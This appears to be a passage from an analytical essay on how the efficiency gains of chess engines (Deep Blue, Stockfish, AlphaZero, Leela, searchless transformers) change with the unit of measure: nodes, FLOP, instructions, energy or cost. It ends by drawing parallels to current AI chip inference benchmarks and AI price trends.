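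The constant is uncertain. The speeds from the later AlphaZero match, 60 million and 60,000, would make it 1,000, while Mike (2019) uses 750 in *Leela vs Stockfish*. The ratio on the first contributor's computer would be 1.4 with a constant of 1,000 and 1.0 with 750. The ratio also changes during a game. The same contributor noticed Stockfish searching well over 20 million nodes per second after a few moves, which lowers the ratio to less than 1.1.

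More seriously, the ratio is supposed to compare hardware but depends on software. If Leela switches from a network of AlphaZero's size to Leela-CNN, each evaluation takes eight times as many operations, so the node rate and the ratio both fall by roughly that factor on the same GPU. If NNUE halves Stockfish's node rate, the ratio doubles on the same CPU. With Stockfish 18 at 500 million positions a second, Leela would need to search 571,000 nodes per second for a ratio of 1. If each node needed an evaluation by Leela-CNN, that would take 46 A100s at their peak rate.

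The ratio also assumes that AlphaZero and Leela count nodes in the same way, which a contributor to the spreadsheet thread questioned, and that the AlphaZero match was fair. The two machines in that match drew similar power, so a ratio of 1 in 2019 meant roughly equal power on hardware of that generation. Testers could have kept this meaning by always timing the same two programs, Stockfish 8 and a network of AlphaZero's size, whichever versions played the games.

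Some testers rejected the idea altogether. A contributor to *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"* (2019) wrote that the true ratio is whatever your home hardware can give you. In *How do you know if your cpu is equal to your gpu?*, Ovyron proposes defining parity by results. For any Stockfish speed above some minimum, Leela can play equally well given a certain thinking time, and every such pair would have a ratio of 1. This avoids counting nodes, but it gives a curve of matching speeds instead of one constant. It also can't show which program is better, because it defines them as equal.

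Mike's experiment measured one end of that curve. Leela searched a single node per move, so it played the move its network rated most probable, while Stockfish 10 searched a fixed number of nodes. Leela scored 92 percent against Stockfish at 750 nodes and 76 percent at 1,500. One Leela node was therefore worth more than 1,500 Stockfish nodes, twice what the constant of 750 implies. Each result comes from only about 55 games, and the exchange rate may be very different at tournament speeds, because Leela can then use search to improve on its network's first choice.

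### FLOP among networks without search

FLOP seem the natural unit for networks that play without search, since each network is a series of dense layers with a fixed amount of arithmetic. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) compares its transformers with AlphaZero's network and with searchless transformers that Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2024, the largest of which has 270 million weights.

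Monroe and Chalmers test two ways of choosing a move. A policy player runs the network once and plays the move with the highest predicted probability. A value player runs the network for every legal move and plays the one that leads to the best score. They assume 20 legal moves per position. The table again doubles their FLOP figures. Their networks, CF-6M and CF-240M, are named for their number of weights in millions.

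| Player | Billion operations per move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy | 3.5 | 1620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero, value | 71 | 1853 | 82.1% |
| CF-6M, policy | 0.43 | 2105 | 65.3% |
| CF-240M, policy | 26 | 2347 | 93.5% |
| CF-240M, value | 512 | 2385 | 97.6% |
| DeepMind 9M, value | 28 | 2007 | 85.5% |
| DeepMind 270M, value | 854 | 2299 | 93.5% |

Monroe and Chalmers report that CF-6M outperforms AlphaZero's network with 8 times less computation, and that CF-240M matches DeepMind's largest model with 30 times less. The figure for AlphaZero's computation is about 19 percent above the count from its layer sizes, and using that count would lower the factor of 8 to about 7. The difference matters little because CF-6M is also 485 points stronger, so the reduction in computation at equal strength must be larger.

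The 30-fold gain is mostly due to how the players choose their moves:

854 ÷ 25.6 = 33 = 20 evaluations instead of 1 × 1.7 for the smaller network

When both networks play as value players, CF-240M needs only 1.7 times less computation than DeepMind's model, though it is also 86 points stronger. The factor of 20 is a real saving because CF-240M plays well from a single evaluation, but 20 is a guess at the number of legal moves. With 35, a common figure for chess, the total saving would be 58-fold.

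Even with a well-defined unit of compute, the efficiency gain depends on how strength is measured. CF-6M has a higher rating than DeepMind's smallest model and uses 66 times fewer operations, but it solves 20 percentage points fewer puzzles. The gain is at least 66-fold if strength is measured by rating, but it can't be calculated from puzzles because CF-6M hasn't matched the DeepMind model's score.

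Running time is also not always proportional to FLOP. On an A100, a single evaluation by CF-240M takes at least 0.3 milliseconds, because the chip must read all the weights. For a batch of 20 evaluations, the chip reads the weights only once and takes about 1.6 milliseconds at peak speed. The value player therefore does 20 times as many operations as the policy player in about five times as long.

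The fairest FLOP comparison here comes from an experiment by Monroe and colleagues, who trained small transformers on the same data with and without a component that adjusts the links between squares to suit the position. A network with the component used 131 million FLOP per evaluation and matched, within the margin of error, the rating of a network without it that used 210 million. Both networks do the same kind of arithmetic and choose a move with one evaluation, so the 1.6-fold gain comes almost entirely from the improved method.

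A network's lead without search only partly carries over to a program that searches. As policy players, Leela-CF is 278 points stronger than Leela-CNN. When Monroe and colleagues put both into Leela's full search with equal time on the same GPUs, the lead was 105 to 112 points. Those games were fast, with 8 to 32 seconds per side plus a small increment, and they started from unbalanced openings, which tend to produce fewer draws and larger rating gaps. But the advantage has held up in tournaments. Versions of Leela with this type of network beat Stockfish in the final of TCEC Cup 11, a knockout event for chess engines, and won two other TCEC events.

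The operations per move also leave out how the networks learned to play. Monroe and Chalmers trained CF-240M on 500 million games that an earlier Leela transformer had played against itself, with about 200 positions per game and 600 nodes per move. That network had about 100 million weights and used most of them once for each of the 64 squares, or roughly 13 billion operations per evaluation:

500 million × 200 × 600 × 13 billion = 8 × 10^23 operations

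This is about 80 times the total for AlphaZero's self-play, although the true figure is lower if many nodes needed no new evaluation. Training CF-240M on those games took about another 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepMind's searchless models learned from positions that Stockfish had scored on CPUs, and a FLOP count would leave out almost all of that scoring.

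## How much the efficiency gain changes with the unit

Deep Blue searched about 36 billion nodes in a three-minute move. Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 to play at roughly the same level, which makes it about 430,000 times more efficient in nodes. In other units, the gain between the same two programs ranges from 15-fold to about two billion-fold.

### Dividing by 68 MIPS

The simplest comparison is Deep Blue's speed divided by the speed of the slowest computer on which Stockfish 8 still plays at 2850 Elo. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* puts the latter speed at 68 MIPS.

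| Figure for Deep Blue | Instructions or operations per second | Gain over 68 MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation equivalent, Hsu's higher count | 8 trillion | 118,000 |
| Emulation equivalent, Moravec | 3 trillion | 44,000 |
| Emulation equivalent, Hsu's lower count | 2 trillion | 29,000 |
| LINPACK score | 11.38 billion | 167 |
| General-purpose power, Moravec | 1 billion | 15 |

The two smallest gains are wrong because they leave out the chess chips. The other three differ only in the assumed number of instructions per position. Hippke estimated the error in his computing figures at perhaps 20 percent and certainly less than 50, which is much smaller than the fourfold uncertainty for Deep Blue. He was probably too confident, since he later found that converting through MIPS overstated one Pentium's speed by a factor of 2.4.

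Dividing one speed by another also assumes that both programs think for the same time. Hippke wrote that his ratings were for tournament conditions like those of 1997, which would mean about three minutes a move. In three minutes, a 68 MIPS processor executes 12 billion instructions. That is 180,000 instructions for each of the roughly 68,000 nodes that Hippke matched to that speed, but Stockfish 8 needs only a few thousand per node on a modern processor. Even a 100 MHz 486, at the search speeds that forum members measured on such processors, would finish 83,000 nodes in 14 to 79 seconds and leave the rest of the three minutes unused.

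The 118,000-fold gain is therefore too low as a ratio of instructions per move. If Stockfish takes 22.5 seconds per move, as in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and Deep Blue takes 180, the gain is eight times larger, about 940,000-fold. Counting the resources each program uses for one move avoids this problem.

### Resources per move

The table uses three minutes a move for Deep Blue and an assumed one minute a move for the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8. It lists Stockfish 8 twice, once slowed to a rating of 2850 and once at the full speed of that match.

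| Per move | Deep Blue | Stockfish 8 at 2850 | Stockfish 8 at full speed | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 23 to 36 billion | 23,000 to 170,000 | 3.6 to 4.2 billion | 3.6 to 4.8 million |
| Emulation-equivalent instructions | 2.3 × 10^14 to 1.4 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^7 to 5 × 10^8 | 6 × 10^12 to 1.2 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^14 |
| Operations performed | 2.1 × 10^14 to 3.4 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^7 to 5 × 10^8 | 6 × 10^12 to 1.2 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^16 to 1.4 × 10^16 |
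| Joules, main chips | 86,000 | 0.03 to 0.25 | 17,400 | 9,600 |
| Joules, whole machine | 1.9 to 2.7 million | 0.06 to 0.5 | 27,000 | 23,000 to 28,000 |
| Hardware cost, 2026 dollars | 4 to 38 | 5 × 10^-9 to 4 × 10^-8 | 0.0025 | 0.007 to 0.02 |

Stockfish runs on general-purpose processors, so its emulation equivalent is the number of instructions it executes, taken here as 1,600 to 3,200 per node. AlphaZero's is an estimate of the instructions ordinary processors would need to run its neural network. Matching its four TPUs would take about 1,240 to 2,900 Haswell cores, which at 2.3 GHz and one instruction per cycle would execute 2.9 to 6.7 trillion instructions a second. Deep Blue's emulation equivalent is 2 to 8 trillion a second, so by this measure Deep Blue and AlphaZero were about equally powerful. The agreement means little, because one Haswell instruction can process 32 of AlphaZero's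 8-bit numbers, while Hsu was counting the ordinary instructions of the 1990s.

The row for operations performed uses a different unit for each system. It counts the work of the logic gates in use, in groups of 32, for Deep Blue, instructions for Stockfish, and 8-bit additions and multiplications for AlphaZero. Each number describes its own machine reasonably well, but the ratios between them are hard to interpret.

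The slowed Stockfish runs on an AMD 5950X desktop processor, which *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists at 71.5 million nodes per second. At that speed, 83,000 nodes take 1.2 milliseconds. AMD rates the processor at 105 watts, and the table assumes 200 watts for the whole computer. One short search can't use all 16 cores efficiently, but the processor could search positions from 16 games at once.

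The dollar figures are the roughest. Deep Blue was never for sale, so its figure is based on an assumed hardware value of $1 million to $10 million in 1997. US consumer prices have about doubled since then. The desktop computer's figure uses an assumed current price of $1,500. The figures for the AlphaZero match use forum members' prices, raised by 30 percent for inflation. All the figures spread the price over three years of constant use and exclude electricity, development and training.

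Assuming constant use is very generous to Deep Blue. Dividing the machine's full cost among only the roughly 260 moves it played in the 1997 match gives $8,000 to $76,000 per move, instead of $4 to $38. This choice changes the cost per move 2,000-fold, far more than any uncertainty about the chips does.

The gains below are ratios of the systems' resources. The Deep Blue gains are based on 200 million positions a second for Deep Blue and 83,000 nodes for Stockfish. The AlphaZero gains are based on games in which AlphaZero had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero still won those games, so the gains in its column are lower limits.

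| Unit | From Deep Blue to Stockfish 8 | From Stockfish 8 to AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 434,000 | 10,000 |
| Emulation-equivalent instructions | 1.4 to 11 million | 0.14 to 0.67 |
| Operations performed | 1.3 to 2.5 million | 0.005 to 0.011 |
| Joules, main chips | 709,000 | 18 |
| Joules, whole machine | 8 to 12 million | 9.6 |
| Hardware cost | 200 million to 2 billion | 1.3 to 3.3 |

Stockfish 8 is far more efficient than Deep Blue in every unit. Whether Stockfish or AlphaZero looks more efficient depends on the unit.

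### Uncertainty in the ratings

The figure for Stockfish ranges from 23,000 to 170,000 nodes. Every gain over Deep Blue would be half as large at 170,000 nodes and 3.6 times as large at 23,000. Using Deep Blue's match average of 126 million positions a second would lower the gains in nodes, instructions and operations by 37 percent. If Deep Blue took 200 seconds a move instead of 180, it searched 40 billion positions a move, and the gain in nodes would be a factor of about 480,000.

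Deep Blue's own rating is less certain than any of these inputs. Its performance rating of 2875 comes from six games and has a standard error of 80 to 100 points. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* plots Deep Blue at 2900, a figure that Hippke chose "a bit arbitrarily". Near this level, Stockfish 8 loses about 105 points each time its search halves, so the node count it needs depends strongly on the target:

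| Rating Stockfish 8 has to match | Nodes per move | Gain in nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2750 | 43,000 | 840,000 |
| 2850 | 83,000 | 434,000 |
| 2900 | 115,000 | 310,000 |
| 2950 | 160,000 | 220,000 |
| 3050 | 336,000 | 107,000 |

The last row assumes that engine ratings run 200 points higher than human ones. Stockfish then needs a rating of 3050 on the engine scale to match a human rated 2850, and three quarters of the gain disappears. This possible bias is more worrying than the standard error because it can only reduce the gain.

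The result also depends on which modern engine is used. In the discussion below his article, Hippke compares Stockfish 8 with Houdini 3. Houdini still gained about 70 points from a doubling at 4 million nodes per move, while Stockfish's gains had dropped below that by about 1 million. Two engines of similar strength at full speed can therefore need quite different numbers of nodes to reach 2850.

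A gain of several hundred thousand is far larger than the one in Christiano's estimate, which is that modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with a fiftieth of the computing. Fritz, which won that championship, ran on a PC, so its programmer had to manage with far fewer nodes than Deep Blue's chips could search. Deep Blue also needed a great deal of extra search to gain its last few rating points. Its smaller version had between a seventh and a tenth of the speed and may have been less than 200 points weaker.

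### Fewer nodes, cheaper nodes and better hardware

Each gain is the product of three factors:

gain = (nodes, old ÷ new) × (cost per node, old ÷ new) × (improvement in hardware)

The number of instructions per node falls from 10,000–40,000 to 1,600–3,200, a factor of 3.1 to 25. Better hardware doesn't count as a gain in this unit, so the last factor is 1.

All three factors affect the gain when it is measured in joules. The 480 chess chips drew 480 watts, or 86,400 joules in three minutes. The 5950X uses 105 watts for 1.2 milliseconds, or 0.12 joules. Dividing the two gives a gain of 709,000, only part of which comes from better chess software.

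However, the 5950X came out more than 20 years after Deep Blue's chips. To take out the progress in processors, suppose the same Stockfish search runs on a 75 MHz Pentium from the mid-1990s. It takes about 13 seconds at 6,200 nodes per second. If the Pentium draws 10 watts, that is 134 joules:

chess chips to Pentium: 86,400 ÷ 134 = 645

Pentium to 5950X: 134 ÷ 0.122 = 1,100

both together: 645 × 1,100 = 709,000

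Replacing Deep Blue's search with Stockfish on a 1990s processor improves efficiency by a factor of 645. The remaining factor of 1,100 comes from 25 years of better processors.

Even the factor of 645 partly reflects hardware. Stockfish searches 434,000 times fewer nodes than Deep Blue, but each node takes 670 times as much energy on the Pentium as it did on a chess chip. Moving from specialized circuits to a general-purpose processor therefore offsets most of the gain from better searching. On the 5950X, a node takes 1.5 microjoules, against 2.4 for Deep Blue's chips, so processor progress since the 1990s has only slightly more than made up for the loss of custom hardware. A chess chip that was constantly busy used 0.4 to 0.5 microjoules per node, which is still less than the 5950X uses.

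The same split works for dollars, assuming that the Pentium computer cost $2,000, or about $4,000 at 2026 prices.

| Unit | Fewer nodes | Cheaper nodes | Better hardware | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 434,000 | 1 | 1 | 434,000 |
| Instructions | 434,000 | 3.1 to 25 | 1 | 1.4 to 11 million |
| Joules, main chips | 434,000 | 1/670 | 1,100 | 709,000 |
| Hardware cost | 434,000 | 1/65 to 1/6.5 | 31,000 | 200 million to 2 billion |

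For joules and dollars, the "cheaper nodes" column compares a Deep Blue node with a Stockfish node on the Pentium. Both values are below 1, which means the Stockfish node used more energy and cost more money. The totals for nodes and joules differ by less than a factor of two, but only because two large factors in the energy comparison nearly cancel. If Hippke's list had ended with a processor from 1999, the node total would be the same, but the energy total would be far lower.

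Much of the fall in nodes had happened by 2003. Deep Junior searched 67 times fewer positions than Deep Blue in the same time, and Stockfish 8 needs about 6,500 times fewer than Deep Junior. Multiplying these two factors gives the 434,000-fold reduction, assuming all three programs played equally well.

### AlphaZero on someone else's hardware

AlphaZero searches 10,000 times fewer nodes than Stockfish and uses about ten times less energy for at least the same strength. But a good deal of the energy saving is due to the TPU. According to Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, the first TPU had 80 times the energy efficiency of a CPU on neural networks. The measurements by Jouppi and colleagues lead to much the same figure for AlphaZero, which would need about 80 Haswell servers to run at its match speed. The energy gain then splits as follows:

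10,000 (fewer nodes) × 1/80,000 (each node on a CPU) × 77 (CPU to TPU) = 9.6

Without the last factor, the product is about an eighth. If AlphaZero had to run on the same kind of processor as Stockfish, it would need about eight times as much energy as Stockfish to play at this level.

Hippke made such a comparison on ordinary processors in *Measuring hardware overhang*. He reports that Leela Chess Zero reaches a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium under tournament conditions, and that Stockfish 8 needs about half as much computing to reach the same rating. This twofold loss is smaller than an eightfold one, but the standard of play was lower, and a small network runs much better on an old computer than AlphaZero's would. Hippke adds that some networks may be too large to run on an old machine.

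Neither result shows that AlphaZero's methods were worse than earlier ones. Its developers chose a large network because they had TPUs, and a team limited to CPUs would have chosen a smaller one. Stockfish's developers did this in 2020, with a network that needs tens of thousands of operations per position, compared with three billion for AlphaZero's.

Even on TPUs, AlphaZero has to play about 13,000 to 16,000 games of 50 moves to save as much energy as its final training run used, not counting the energy spent on testing Stockfish. At equal strength, it saves about 24 kilojoules on each one-minute move.

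### The weakest number

Work per node is the least certain number in every comparison. Researchers measured or reported the speed of all these programs, usually to within a factor of two, but estimates of Deep Blue's work per node range from under 4,000 instructions to 40,000. The Stockfish estimate of 1,600 to 3,200 instructions per node depends on a guess at instructions per cycle. AlphaZero's arithmetic is easy to count, but converting it to instructions can change the comparison with Stockfish eightfold.

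Running two programs on the same machine removes the problem, because an experimenter can measure time directly without assuming how many instructions a node takes. Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 run on the same PC, so the measured 32-fold gain between them doesn't depend on that assumption. Deep Junior could in principle also play modern programs on one computer. AlphaZero could be tested on a CPU, but the result would mainly reflect how poorly the CPU suits the program. Deep Blue can't be compared this way because it has no machine in common with any other program.

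### Which unit answers which question

The best unit for measuring progress in chess software is time on one machine, provided the machine and the standard of play are stated with the number. For Deep Blue, the nearest substitute is an estimate that a well-written program would have needed 0.3 to 2 trillion instructions a second to play as well. Over three minutes, that is 200,000 to 2.7 million times as many instructions as Stockfish 8 needs. This range depends on a guess about how many instructions a hypothetical program would have needed.

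Dollars are a good unit for questions about affordability, such as when a club player could first buy a computer that played as well as a world champion. Better and cheaper hardware is part of the answer, so there is no reason to adjust for it. The price should include everything the buyer needs, but development costs only to the extent that the buyer pays for them.

Joules are appropriate for questions about physical limits, such as how many games a data centre can run on its power supply or how far chess hardware is from the best that transistors allow. The energy measured has to include host computers and cooling for a data centre, but should include only the chips when judging the quality of the circuits. The gain from Deep Blue to Stockfish 8 is more than ten times larger for whole machines than for chips, so a figure in joules is of little use unless readers know which equipment it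 covers.

The emulation equivalent is the right unit for measuring what special-purpose hardware achieved. In that unit, Hsu's designs gave IBM the equivalent of 3,700 to 15,000 Pentium Pros.

Node counts measure only how selective a search is. By that standard, the thousandfold efficiency gain that Hassabis described is real, because AlphaZero beats Stockfish while searching about a thousandth as many positions. But searching fewer positions does not mean that AlphaZero needs less hardware or electricity.

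### A current parallel

The same difficulty affects comparisons of today's AI chips. Chipmakers advertise FLOP/s, but a chip running a language model may spend most of its time moving data. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an alternative, the Inference Performance Index. (Inference means running a trained model.) According to *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

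Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes an index that models how much of a fixed workload each chip can handle. It scores each chip relative to one NVIDIA GB300, a recent AI chip, so a chip that scores 0.5 handles half as much as a GB300. The workload is agentic, meaning a model works through a long task in many steps and has to keep a lot of earlier text available.

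On this workload, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of a few years earlier, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s, so comparing FLOP/s understates the gain by a factor of about ten. Part of the difference comes from the connections between chips. GB300 chips connected in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the modelled capacity per chip of nearly identical chips in groups of eight.

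Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), published six months before the index, contains a simpler model that makes the role of memory easier to see. The model assumes that a group of requests takes as long as the arithmetic or the data movement, whichever is slower. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open model, the times for B simultaneous users are roughly:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

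data movement: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Each user sends 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) and receives 1,000. The 869 milliseconds are for reading the model's weights from memory, once for each of the 1,000 answer tokens, and all the users share that time. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and the data movement 919. Arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 870 users. A rack of GB300 chips does arithmetic 1.5 times as fast but has the same memory bandwidth, so by this calculation it would serve these 100 users no faster. AlphaZero's TPUs had the same problem on a smaller scale, since each had to evaluate at least 21 positions together to make reading the weights worthwhile.

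Epoch AI then adjusted the model to fit 111 benchmark runs. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth. This lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the comparison covers all AI chips sold up to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, provide nearly three quarters of the agentic capacity. The ratio of the two growth factors, about 1.8, is the increase in useful work per unit of compute, which a count in FLOP/s would miss.

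Like any unit tied to a task, the index has the drawback that its scores would change with the task. The May model, for example, put growth at 3.4-fold a year for both short and long requests, the same as its figure for compute growth. That estimate used a different workload and period, so it doesn't contradict the index, but it shows that including memory in the calculation doesn't always produce faster growth than FLOP/s.

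Comparisons also need to give each user the same speed, much as chess comparisons need equal Elo. Nexithon Technologies cites benchmark results for NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system, which produced about 48,900 tokens a second with 1,536 simultaneous requests (32 per user) and about 800 a second with five (161 per user). Someone comparing two systems could get almost any ratio by choosing a different number of users for each.

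Measured price trends for AI models also depend on the unit. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds that the price of using the same model fell by about 10 percent a year, while the price of a given level of quality fell by about 52 percent. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens per task. Zhu measures quality with benchmark scores. Removing benchmarks that may have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but shifted the quality-adjusted price trend by 0.49 log points a year, an amount equal to two thirds of the original trend. A chess engine rating list can likewise rank every program correctly but overstate the gaps between them, which makes any efficiency gain calculated from those gaps too large.
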